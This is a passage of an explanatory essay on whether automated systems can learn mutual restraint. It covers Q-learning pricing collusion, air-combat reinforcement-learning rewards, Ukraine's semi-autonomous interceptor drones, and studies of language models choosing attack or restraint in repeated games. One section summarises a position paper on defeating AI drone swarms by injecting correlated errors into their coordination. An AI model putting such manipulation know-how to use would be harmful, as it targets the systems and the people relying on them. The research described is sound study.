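- Whenever one player learned from a move, the others updated their estimates as if they had made it themselves.
- The players voted each round on whether to defer to a sovereign. If more than half voted yes, all of them had to stay put and farm until the next vote.
- A successful vote earned every player a bonus, and a failed one cost those who had voted yes 10 points.

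With these changes, invasions fell to zero within runs of 250,000 steps, while the ordinary Q-learners kept invading. The comparison isn't quite even, because Long let the ordinary learners vote and collect the bonus but not learn from it. He also didn't test the mechanisms separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

More importantly, the vote bound the players who had voted no. No authority can bind the fleets of two states at war, and neither state would share what its weapons had learned. Long's result is therefore closer to an enforced agreement than to tacit restraint.

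### Programs that learned not to undercut each other

Price competition is the most thoroughly studied case of programs that hold back without an agreement. Here the equivalent of an attack is a price cut. A firm that undercuts its rival wins customers, but if both firms keep cutting, both lose profit.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. In each period, both programs chose one of 15 prices at the same time, knowing only the two prices from the period before. They could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude. The study measures the result by the profit gain:

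profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0% under ordinary competition and 100% if the firms together earn as much as a monopoly. Across a wide range of learning settings, the average gain was 70–90%, and about 85% in the main case. On the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, moving 85% of the way from mutual attack (1) to mutual restraint (3) would give each side 2.7. Training took a long time, about 850,000 periods on average in a typical setting.

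Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and over the next few periods both gradually returned to their earlier prices. This resembles how the trench battalions retaliated after a breach and then let the sector go quiet. The high prices also depended on how much weight the programs gave to later profits, as the theory of repeated games predicts. When that weight was much lower (a discount factor of 0.35), the gain fell from over 80% to 16%. It rose slightly again at even lower discount factors, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that lowering the discount factor also affected how well the programs learned.

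### Retaliation or habit?

High prices alone do not show that the programs deter each other. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarises later work by Calvano and colleagues, who call collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain it and "spurious" if the programs have just failed to find a profitable price cut. The paper also proves that Q-learning programs can get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting, and gives a minimum probability for this.

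Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested which kind the 2020 experiment had produced. They trained 1,024 new pairs of programs, switched learning off and repeated the forced price cut. As in the original experiment, the rival usually cut its price too, doing so in 1,013 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both programs returned to their earlier pattern of prices, after 4.7 periods on average.

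They then forced one program to *raise* its price, which is a move towards cooperation. The rival still cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices again returned to where they had been. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same response to price rises. In 914 pairs, the two programs ended up in the same pattern from every starting point, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. A weapon that responded to cooperation in this way might fire on an enemy for pulling back.

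The retaliation also failed to make every attack unprofitable. A one-period price cut like the forced one lost money in 92% of pairs, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible way to exploit each program and found that it raised profit by 17.5% on average. They conclude that the high prices lasted because neither program ever tried to exploit the other this way. Calvano and colleagues had found that their programs were close to the best reply, losing only 0.2% on average in the main case. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute the earlier statistics, but they reject the idea that punishment kept prices high.

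Its last test paired each program with one from a different training run. An index of how far prices stood above the competitive level fell 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134, because each program had learned to keep prices high with one particular partner. In a similar test by Eschenbaum and colleagues, prices stayed high after a change of partner if each program could see only its own last price. But those programs could not reciprocate directly without seeing their rival's price, so their behavior was closer to an unconditional habit of charging more.

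Programs may still be able to learn real retaliation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that punishment rules written by hand fit into the same table of estimates, so the programs could have represented such a rule. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) played against other algorithms and learned a rule that rewards mutual cooperation and punishes a deviation for exactly one period.

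The pricing studies are good evidence that two programs can reach mutual restraint through their actions, without exchanging messages and without anyone intending it. They are much weaker evidence that the programs would defend that restraint against an opponent looking for a way around it, as an enemy would.

### Why war is a harder case

A firm that loses customers to a price cut can set a new price in the next period, but a fleet that loses half its strength in a surprise attack can retaliate only with the other half. A more damaging attack therefore draws a weaker punishment. Permanent losses also make attacking more attractive. In the apple example above, removing a rival for 25 steps gained the attacker 2.5 apples. If the rival never came back and 500 steps remained, the attacker would gain 50. In Gathering, players likewise fired more when a hit removed the rival for longer.

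The other difficulty is the amount of practice that learning requires. Two fleets that met a thousand times a day would need more than two years to reach 850,000 encounters. They would also spend much of that time acting at random, because Q-learning needs random trials to discover what works. Under the exploration formula in the main case of the pricing experiment, each program still chooses at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods. These random choices lose the pricing programs some profit, but in weapons they could kill someone or start a wider fight.

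Armed forces can avoid this by training in simulation, but then a weapon practises against its own side's model of the enemy. When it meets the real enemy, it faces an unfamiliar opponent, as the rematched pricing programs did. Calvano and colleagues found that those programs could partly recover if they kept learning. Their profit gain first fell from 85% to about 20%, and the recovery took tens of thousands of further periods. Any software update on either side could make the opponents unfamiliar to each other again.

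The choice of practice partner matters too. A military will usually want to train its weapons against the most dangerous opponent it can simulate, and the Territory bots became aggressive when they trained against opponents like that. If the training is also zero-sum, as in a simulated dogfight, no outcome is better for both sides, so the weapon can't learn to reach one.

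## Air-combat programs and Ukraine's interceptor drones

The best-known simulated dogfights took place in 2020 at the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s against each other and against human pilots. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second overall and beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

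A plane did damage, without firing shots, whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. The damage per second fell linearly from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. A plane won when its opponent ran out of health or flew below 1,000 feet. If neither happened within 300 simulated seconds, the match was a draw.

The simulator rewarded a program only for the damage it did. A program early in training might never get the opponent in its sights and would then receive no reward, so the Lockheed team added its own rewards. The part of the program that chose between manoeuvres received a reward for having the opponent in its sights and a penalty of the same weight for being in the opponent's. It also received a small penalty for pointing away from the opponent, so two planes that turned away and left the fight would both have lost points.

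One of the manoeuvring styles, called the "conservative shooter", did not involve restraint despite its name. It favoured positions from which the aircraft could keep hitting the opponent, even if each hit did less damage, and put more emphasis on staying out of the opponent's sights.

DARPA's wider programme later moved to full-scale aircraft. In 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Because the opponent was human, the flights are not evidence of how two AI-flown aircraft would behave toward each other.

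### Why counting losses rules out a truce

Suppose each side's score is the enemy's losses minus its own, and every attack destroys one enemy platform.

| | B holds | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets +1 |
| **A attacks** | A gets +1, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both attack, each destroys one platform and loses one, which scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as if neither had fired and both planes were intact. A truce therefore offers neither side anything, while attacking gains A one point whatever B does.

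Now add a further cost, c, for each platform a side loses. Mutual attack then gives each side −c, and a side that holds while the other attacks gets −1 − c. Mutual restraint still gives 0, so for any c above zero this is a prisoner's dilemma. Under permanent retaliation, an attack gains 1 point today and loses c points in every later encounter. Restraint can therefore last if

1 ≤ c × δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/(1 + c).

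With c = 0, the attacker loses nothing later, so restraint cannot last. For restraint to last with c = 0.1, the sides must be at least 91% likely to meet again. This threshold falls to 50% with c = 1 and 25% with c = 3. Tit-for-tat has the same thresholds in this game, because attacking gains one point whether or not the other side attacks.

In a single encounter, A gains a point by attacking however valuable its own planes are, because its losses depend on what B does. A higher c makes attacking less attractive only if B might retaliate in a later encounter.

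The example also assumes that both attacks hit. If instead only the faster attack hits, and each side is equally likely to be faster, mutual attack gives each side an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1 − c) = −c/2, and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + c/2), or 2/3 when c = 1. If the enemy is about to attack, A now gains 1 + c/2 points by attacking, instead of 1. A side that values its planes more then has a stronger reason to attack if it expects the enemy to attack.

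### Teamwork on one side

Several newer papers have "cooperative air combat" in their titles. They mean cooperation between aircraft on the same side.

*DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that assigns its aircraft roles such as leader and supporter, with a separate training task that encourages several aircraft to concentrate on one enemy. The program won 87% of its simulated battles. The whole team gains points for each kill and for winning, and loses points for each death and for losing. If the team loses more points for a death than it gains for a kill, the difference acts like c in the example above. Each aircraft can choose from eleven manoeuvres and a missile launch, so it could hold fire but has no way to tell the enemy that it is doing so deliberately.

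The final result in Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, is worth 1,000 points for a win, −1,000 for a loss and 0 for anything else. That is the c = 0 case. Each aircraft also earns a small reward at every step for pointing at the nearest enemy from close range:

(1 − θ/π) × exp(−d/D)

where θ is the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and the enemy, d is the distance and D is the range of an engagement. An aircraft that flies straight at an enemy at distance D earns 0.37, and one that flies directly away earns 0. This part of the reward isn't zero-sum, since two aircraft approaching head-on both earn it. But they earn it for closing in, so it pushes them towards a fight.

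*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) penalises losses more heavily. Teams of three aircraft fight with cannon, and a commander program assigns each aircraft to attack, manoeuvre for position or defend. The commander gains 1 to 5 points for a kill, depending on the angle of the attack, and loses 5 when one of its own aircraft is destroyed. A one-for-one trade in which the kill is worth k points therefore scores k − 5, which is never above zero. The threshold for lasting restraint is k/5, which ranges from 0.2 for the least valuable kills to 1 for the most valuable.

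So this score would allow a truce, but the training doesn't. The commander's opponents attack 40% of the time, manoeuvre for position 40% and defend 20%, whether or not the commander has spared them. Each battle also starts afresh. An aircraft caught in the enemy's firing zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed in each step of a hundredth of a second. Its chance of surviving three steps is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so there is hardly any time to retaliate.

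Researchers could test the effect of c directly with *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), an open simulator for long-range air combat. It lets users set separate weights for survival, missile hits and winning, and train both teams at once. A user could raise the weight on survival and see whether the two teams fire less. To test reciprocity, the user would also have to let the same teams meet repeatedly and give each program a record of what the other did last time.

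### How an interceptor reaches a Shahed

Scientific American's *Drone-on-Drone Combat in Ukraine Marks a New Era of Aerial Warfare* describes early fights in which hobby quadcopters, which both sides used to watch enemy positions, rammed each other. Ukraine now builds interceptor drones in large numbers, mainly to stop the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies to its target and explodes. Russia calls its own versions Geran.

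The drone-news site DroneXL, relaying a New York Times dispatch, describes a demonstration of the P1-SUN, an interceptor that the Ukrainian company SkyFall makes for about $1,000:

1. The pilot flies the interceptor towards the target, in this case a replica Shahed.
2. The onboard software spots the target, long before the pilot could, and marks it with a green square on the screen.
3. The pilot orders the software to follow the target and lets go of the controls.
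4. The interceptor steers itself towards the target.
5. The pilot presses a button to order the strike.

The software had been trained on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. According to SkyFall, AI has helped its interceptors hit dozens of Shahed-type drones since November. The company counts thousands of interceptions in all, so human pilots apparently still carry out most of them.

Other interceptors divide the task between human and software differently. The Zirka runs its image-recognition software on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer, and can spot a target up to a kilometre away. Once the operator confirms what the target is, the software takes over tracking, but the pilot still controls the closing speed, according to El Español's *Zirka, el dron ucraniano con inteligencia artificial* (2026).

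Interceptor drones have little time to act as they close on a target. A Zirka flying at 340 km/h that approaches a propeller-driven Shahed from behind at 185 km/h covers the last kilometre between them in about 23 seconds. If an interceptor flying at 400 km/h meets a jet-powered Geran-5 flying head-on at 600 km/h, they close the same distance in 3.6 seconds. Faster drones can also cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups on the ground from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026).

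Russia launched 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 2,800 in August, according to Ukrainian air force figures in N1's *Ukrajinci razvili novi dron za borbu protiv najbržih ruskih letjelica*. Ukraine usually stops more than 90% of propeller-driven drones. President Zelensky put the rate for jet-powered drones at 57% on 28 September, according to Kyiv Independent's *New interceptor drone destroys two Russian Geran-5 drones in first week*. N1 gives 55% for September, while CBS News' *Ukraine says it has intercepted a Russian jet-powered drone with a laser* dates the 57% to June. The date matters because, at 57%, about 150 of June's jet-powered drones would have got through, compared with about 1,200 of August's.

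New interceptors are meant to close the gap. Anews' *German-Ukrainian firm says interceptor downed Russian Geran-5 drone in Ukraine* (2026) reports a company's claim that its SPYS interceptor, which flies at about 450 km/h, shot down a jet-powered Geran-5. A Geran-5 flying at 600 km/h would outrun the interceptor, so the interceptor would have to approach head-on or from the side, which leaves less time for a human decision.

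### What 95% automation leaves to the operator

On 8 June 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that an interceptor had shot down a Shahed in Kharkiv Oblast with 95% of the process automated. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), he said the operator selects the target in software with one click, and the drone flies to it, recognises it and homes in. InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026) adds that the operator watches the targets move in real time and gives the order to strike. DroneXL names the maker as MaXon, describes two buttons instead of one click, and gives a price of about $3,500 per interceptor.

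Neither account of Fedorov's announcement explains how he arrived at 95%. The figure is the share of the work that the system automates, not its success rate. (Euromaidan Press separately reports that Ukraine shoots down 95% of Shaheds.) The remaining 5% includes choosing the target and deciding whether to attack at all. Because a human chooses the target, the interceptor isn't an autonomous weapon system in the Pentagon's sense. The P1-SUN's pilot orders the strike near the target, but Fedorov's operator may have made that decision earlier, by clicking before the interceptor took off.

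SkyFall is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. One pilot could then oversee several interceptions at once, which matters because Ukraine is short of trained pilots. DroneXL notes that nobody has said publicly what happens to the steps that require a human when hundreds of Shaheds arrive faster than operators can approve strikes. The companies say human confirmation is no longer technically necessary and describe it as an ethical choice.

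### Reports of kills without an operator

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses the most serious claim, that ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human input. Its only source is the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. The claim is possible, but a single source from the industry is weak evidence.

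According to the same article, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. This seems to conflict with Fedorov's description, in which AI recognises the Shahed and guides the drone to it. Perhaps the ban covers only some targets or is no longer followed.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) relays similar reports of a Russian swarm drone that detects and selects targets by itself and can strike without an operator's approval. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert had observed the swarm, so the evidence comes from the opposing side. The institute still concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale in June 2025.

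Claims of autonomous interceptors are easier to believe, partly because a drone in open sky is easier to recognise than a soldier among other soldiers. Scientific American reported that the American DroneHunter, which Ukraine was already using, catches enemy drones in nets and makes all its own decisions once deployed. In July 2026, РБК-Україна's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів* presented a video of LITAVR, describing it as the first fully autonomous copter-type interceptor. A video of one working system doesn't show that such systems are in general use. Interfax-Ukraine's *Former Defense Minister showcases combat results of new interceptor drone* reported that in October Fedorov, by then out of office, still described interception without an operator as a goal for his new interceptor.

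"Uncrewed" can also be mistaken for "autonomous". In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that people steered all of them remotely.

### Why the drones do not spare each other

None of these accounts describes a drone sparing an enemy drone because the enemy had held back. That is only limited evidence that this never happens, because companies publish videos of their hits and nobody publishes videos of two drones flying past each other. A failure can also look like restraint to the people being targeted. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

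Still, there are good reasons to expect no restraint here. A basic Shahed is on a one-way flight to a target that its crew chose before launch. It doesn't attack the interceptor, so it has no attack to give up in return for being spared. If the interceptor holds fire, the Shahed goes on to hit a power station or a block of flats. Russia could offer restraint by launching fewer Shaheds, but its commanders would have to make that decision on the ground. (DroneXL reports that Russia has fitted air-to-air missiles to some attack drones. Those drones could at least choose whether to attack an interceptor.)

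The machines are also expendable. An interceptor that explodes against its target destroys one platform and loses one, so each successful interception would score −c in the example above. Ukraine instead counts what the Shahed would have destroyed, and by that measure losing a $1,000 interceptor hardly matters. If c is 0.01, restraint requires δ to be at least 0.99. War games with human players have tested how much owners mind losing a machine and whether they retaliate for the loss.

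Even if both sides wanted restraint, these machines would have no way to arrange it in the few seconds available. The interceptor's software looks for the shape of an enemy drone, and a Shahed programmed for restraint would have the same shape as any other. Designers have built signals into drones for their own side, such as the different wing colours that let the Russian swarm drones recognise one another.

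Reconnaissance drones operate in conditions closer to those in the trenches. They return after a flight, and the same units may send them over the same stretch of front day after day. Opposing units could both benefit from leaving each other's reconnaissance drones alone. But a drone that survives can direct artillery onto the soldiers below, so sparing it endangers them. The early quadcopters rammed each other despite the possible benefit of restraint.

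### The enemy's coordination as a target

A swarm is vulnerable to disrupted coordination as well as to the loss of its drones. Imani and Lan (2026) argue in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* that an enemy with AI can defeat a group of autonomous machines this way. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiments.

No drone in a group sees the whole situation. Each acts on its own observations and a few messages from its neighbours, and the group works only if the drones' assumptions are compatible. Designers usually expect errors to be random and therefore to roughly cancel out. But an intelligent enemy can cause small errors that all push in the same direction, for example by blocking a message or distorting what a sensor detects. It can time them for when the group is dividing up tasks or handing one over.

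Suppose two drones are guarding a bridge and the enemy delays one message. Each drone records the northern approach as covered by the other, so neither covers it. Both are working correctly and neither reports a fault. If the drones also learn from experience, they may treat the misleading outcome as normal and repeat the mistake. Imani and Lan expect such errors to accumulate until the group suddenly stops coordinating.

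Imani and Lan call for research on keeping a team's behaviour safe under this kind of attack. By "team" they mean one side, as the air-combat papers do, and they treat the opponent only as a source of deception. That is reasonable in war, but it makes tacit restraint harder. A drone might hold fire to show goodwill or to lure the enemy's machines closer. Both are meant to change what those machines predict, so software hardened against manipulation might ignore both.

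The paper also predicts that the advantage will go to the side that stays unpredictable while learning how its opponent makes decisions. Tit-for-tat, however, deters an attack only if the enemy can predict the response. An enemy that knows how a swarm will respond to every shot could fire one to draw the swarm out of position.

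## Language models in a repeated game of attack or restraint

An interceptor closing on a Shahed drone has a few seconds to act and no way to signal. Language models, AI systems trained on text, can take part in slower exchanges where they choose an action, send a message and give reasons. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested whether the models would refrain from attacking one another in a game with only two choices.

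In each round, the players choose at the same time between "attack" and "do nothing". If anyone attacks, the game ends after that round. The prompt ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, without giving numbers. Attacking a passive opponent is best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the opponent attacks. The program stops any remaining game after ten rounds, but in the baseline version the players know only that the number of rounds is unknown. If the game is still going, a player can infer that its opponent has not attacked.

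Of three other versions of the game, one adds a third player, one tells the players that there are exactly ten rounds, and one lets them send each other public messages. Four models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) each played all four versions 20 times, for a total of 320 games. Every game was between copies of the same model.

### How often the games ended in war

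Chupilkin counts a game as a war if anyone attacks in any round. The table gives the share of games that ended this way. (Some of the figures for single models follow from his averages by arithmetic.)

| | Baseline | Three players | Known last round | Messages | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96.3% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 85% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% | 75% |
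| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 32.5% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% | 72.2% |

The choice of model affected the outcome more than most changes to the game. In the baseline, Sonnet never attacked, while GPT-5 went to war in 19 games out of 20. Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in round one and the other in round two. The remaining 28 games stayed peaceful for all ten rounds. The first round therefore determined the outcome of nearly every game, and the models did not drift into war or learn to trust each other over time.

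Adding a third player would raise the number of wars even if nobody behaved differently, because one more player might attack. If two players each attacked half the time, war would break out in 75% of games (1 − 0.5² = 0.75), which matches GPT-5 Mini's baseline rate. With three such players, the rate would be 87.5%. The same calculation for all four models gives an average of about 71%, so the extra player alone accounts for roughly a third of the rise from 65% to 81.3%. The rest reflects a change in behaviour, most clearly in Sonnet, which never attacked in the two-player baseline.

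### A known last round

When the players knew there were exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them starting in round one. Game theorists explain this with backward induction, which means reasoning backward from the last move. Both players will attack in round ten, so neither has a reason to hold fire in round nine, and so on back to round one. Gemini and GPT-5 both gave this argument in their stated reasons.

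The argument works in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where play continues after an attack. Here an attack ends the game, so the argument also needs an assumption about whether payoffs add up across rounds, which the prompt doesn't specify. If they do, and the four outcomes are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before, from best to worst, a player who attacks a restrained opponent in round nine gets 5. A player who holds fire gets 3, then 1 from the mutual attack in round ten, for a total of 4. Attacking is therefore better, and the comparison is the same in every earlier round.

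But if attacking a restrained opponent were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the ranking would stay the same, and holding fire in round nine would yield 4, compared with 3.5 for attacking. Two players who trusted each other could then hold fire until round ten. If only the final outcome counts, the argument for attacking at once holds for any numbers in that order. The ranking in the prompt therefore doesn't settle whether to attack at once, and the models had to supply their own assumptions.

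Other experiments show that models do not always attack in the first round when they know which round is last. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with numerical payoffs. The models were told there would be ten rounds, and play continued after a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and more than half the time through round nine, then never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with a typical 10–20% for people.

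Part of the contrast comes from the way Chupilkin counts wars. If two players each have an independent 0.57 probability of holding fire in round ten, both do so only about a third of the time, and he would record the other games as wars. But that doesn't explain why three quarters of his wars began in round one. The two experiments also used different models, payoffs and consequences of an attack, so it's hard to say which difference matters most.

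Hiding when the game will end helps sustain cooperation between language models. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma without knowing its length, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round.

### Messages that nobody had read yet

The number of wars fell from 52 to 34 when players could send messages. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling, reciprocity and the shared expectations the players built up. However, as he describes the design, a player sees its opponent's message only in the round after it is sent, and 33 of the 34 wars began in round one. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came before either player had read a message from the other.

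Games that got past the first round almost always stayed peaceful, with or without messages. One of 29 such games later ended in war in the baseline, compared with one of 47 when the models could send messages. The experiment therefore provides fairly good evidence that the prospect of talking made the models less likely to attack, but very little evidence about whether the talking itself prevented war.

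GPT-5 used the messages most elaborately. In one game, it proposed that a player who wanted to end the truce should first announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", so that neither side had to fear a surprise attack. About 29% of GPT-5's messages proposed rules like this, while 49% openly argued for attacking.

Nothing in the game makes a player keep such a promise. With the numbers above, a player who announces its attack gets 3 in the current round and 1 in the next, when both attack, for a total of 4. A player who promises an announcement and then attacks without one gets 5, and the victim can't punish the breach because the game is over.

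### An attack that ends the game

The main difference between this game and the encounters in the trenches is that the side attacked cannot retaliate, whereas a battalion could answer a breach the same day. Tit-for-tat is impossible here because it requires retaliating in the next round, and no round follows an attack. The game is a better model of a first strike that decides a war than of daily contact between two drone fleets.

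An attacker may still give up future payoffs. If payoffs are summed across rounds and δ is the continuation probability, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ) and an immediate attack on a restrained opponent is worth 5, so restraint is better when δ is at least 0.4. Suppose δ = 0.9, p is the chance that the opponent holds fire in round one, and an opponent that does so will keep doing so. Holding fire is then worth 30p and attacking is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, so holding fire is better if p is more than about 4%.

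If only the final outcome counts, holding fire is worth 3p and attacking is always better. Sonnet and GPT-5 may have differed in how they interpreted the prompt more than in how aggressive they were. Sonnet's stated reasons included giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes", which assumes that payoffs add up across rounds. GPT-5's stated reason was that attacking in round one would protect it from the worst payoff. A prompt with explicit numerical payoffs and a rule for adding them would distinguish between these explanations.

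The prompt also gives each model the two possible actions, the ranking of outcomes and notice when an attack has ended the game. A military system would have to work out much of this for itself, and would have to judge from jammed or partial sensor data whether the enemy had attacked at all. No player in Chupilkin's game can misfire or mistake a harmless act for an attack, so the game can't show how models would handle such accidents, which badly disrupt tit-for-tat.

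Chupilkin warns that the stated reasons are generated text and may not reflect a model's thinking. The prompt puts the action first, then the message, then the reasoning, so a model that follows this order writes its explanation after its choice. Peaceful games also weigh more heavily in the counts of different kinds of reasoning, because a peaceful game of ten rounds produces 20 explanations and a war in round one produces two. Chupilkin found that about half of the baseline explanations dealt with the benefits of cooperating when the end of the game is unknown, but the 28 peaceful games supplied more than four fifths of all baseline explanations.

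### Tournaments in which players could retaliate

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) let play continue after an attack. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and collected nearly 32,000 choices from language models. In most tournaments, the models also faced simple programs, including tit-for-tat, permanent retaliation and a player that chose at random. The prompt stated the payoffs, which were the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used here. It also gave the chance that the match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75% (a continuation probability δ of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25).

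Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well gained copies from one phase to the next:

new copies = old copies × (strategy's score per move / average score)²

A strategy with two copies that scored 25% above the average would get 2 × 1.25² = 3.1, which rounds to 3. (The program then adjusted the total to keep the population constant.)

The tournaments with the more advanced pair of models gave these rates of cooperation:

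| δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation makes restraint worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.5, so the collapse in Gemini's cooperation at 0.25 fits the theory. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative when it should have become less so. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase of that tournament. By the end, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places, and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with an attack held the other eight.

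This is better evidence about reciprocity than Chupilkin's game provides, because players could respond to an attack and the prompt stated the payoffs clearly. It also shows both ways restraint can go wrong. One model kept showing restraint toward opponents who exploited it, and the other almost completely stopped showing restraint when another meeting became unlikely. Two enemy fleets would not be given δ, and each might estimate it differently.

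The models were small and are now old, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Cooperation rates also don't transfer well between experiments. Affonso found that GPT-4o mini cooperated only 50% of the time, and that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell to 1.5% by GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over a few generations.

### Contracts, mediators and repetition

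In Chupilkin's game, the players could influence each other only through their actions and messages. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested which additions to a game would get models to cooperate. Six models (counting one twice, with and without reasoning) played four social dilemmas against each other, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without any additions, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, attacked or otherwise defected almost every time.

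The simplest addition was repetition, in which the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see how a new partner had treated others. One version showed only the partner's own record, and a fuller version also showed the records of that partner's past partners.

Mediation let players hand their decision to a third party with a published plan. For example, the third party might hold fire for both players if both delegate, and attack on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Under this plan and the payoffs used earlier, if one side delegates, the other gets 3 by delegating too but only 1 by attacking.

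Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on their actions. Suppose that whoever attacks a restrained opponent must pay it 3 points. The attacker then keeps 2 of its 5 points, less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. The victim gets 3 instead of 0. Holding fire is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does.

On the scale below, 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after simulated selection, in which better-scoring models became more common.

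| Addition to the game | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that models can easily see the new incentives that contracts and mediators create, but have to interpret a reputation. He also cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that another design might change the ranking.

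The two most effective additions are the hardest to provide in war. One requires someone to make the attacker pay, and the other requires both armies to hand control of their weapons to the mediator. Repetition needs no outsider, so its score is the most relevant one for opposing weapons, although a player that loses a round in CoopEval loses only points and can still retaliate.

Tewolde and colleagues left non-binding messages out of the comparison because defecting remains the best choice in a one-off dilemma, whatever the players have said. GPT-5's promise to announce an attack is one such message. Messages can have more effect in a repeated game with no known end, because restraint may already be worthwhile there if both sides expect it, and messages can help create that expectation.

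### When models think the opponent is like them

Chupilkin's players were copies of the same model, but the baseline prompt did not include this fact. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested the effect of such information in a 2026 preprint, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They told nine models how similar their opponent was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

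Six models always attacked at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini attacked at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven cases out of ten, then fell back to zero as similarity rose further. GPT-4o sometimes attacked and sometimes cooperated at every level.

Kundu and colleagues propose a simple rule that fits much of this behaviour. Let b be the chance that the opponent will switch to attacking if the player does. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who abandons mutual restraint expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5, or 5 − 4b. Holding fire yields 3, so it is better when b is above 0.5. The rule relies on evidential decision theory, as did the earlier argument about two sides with nearly identical software. Models that kept attacking, such as GPT-5.4 mini, tended to describe the opponent as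 a separate decision-maker they could not influence.

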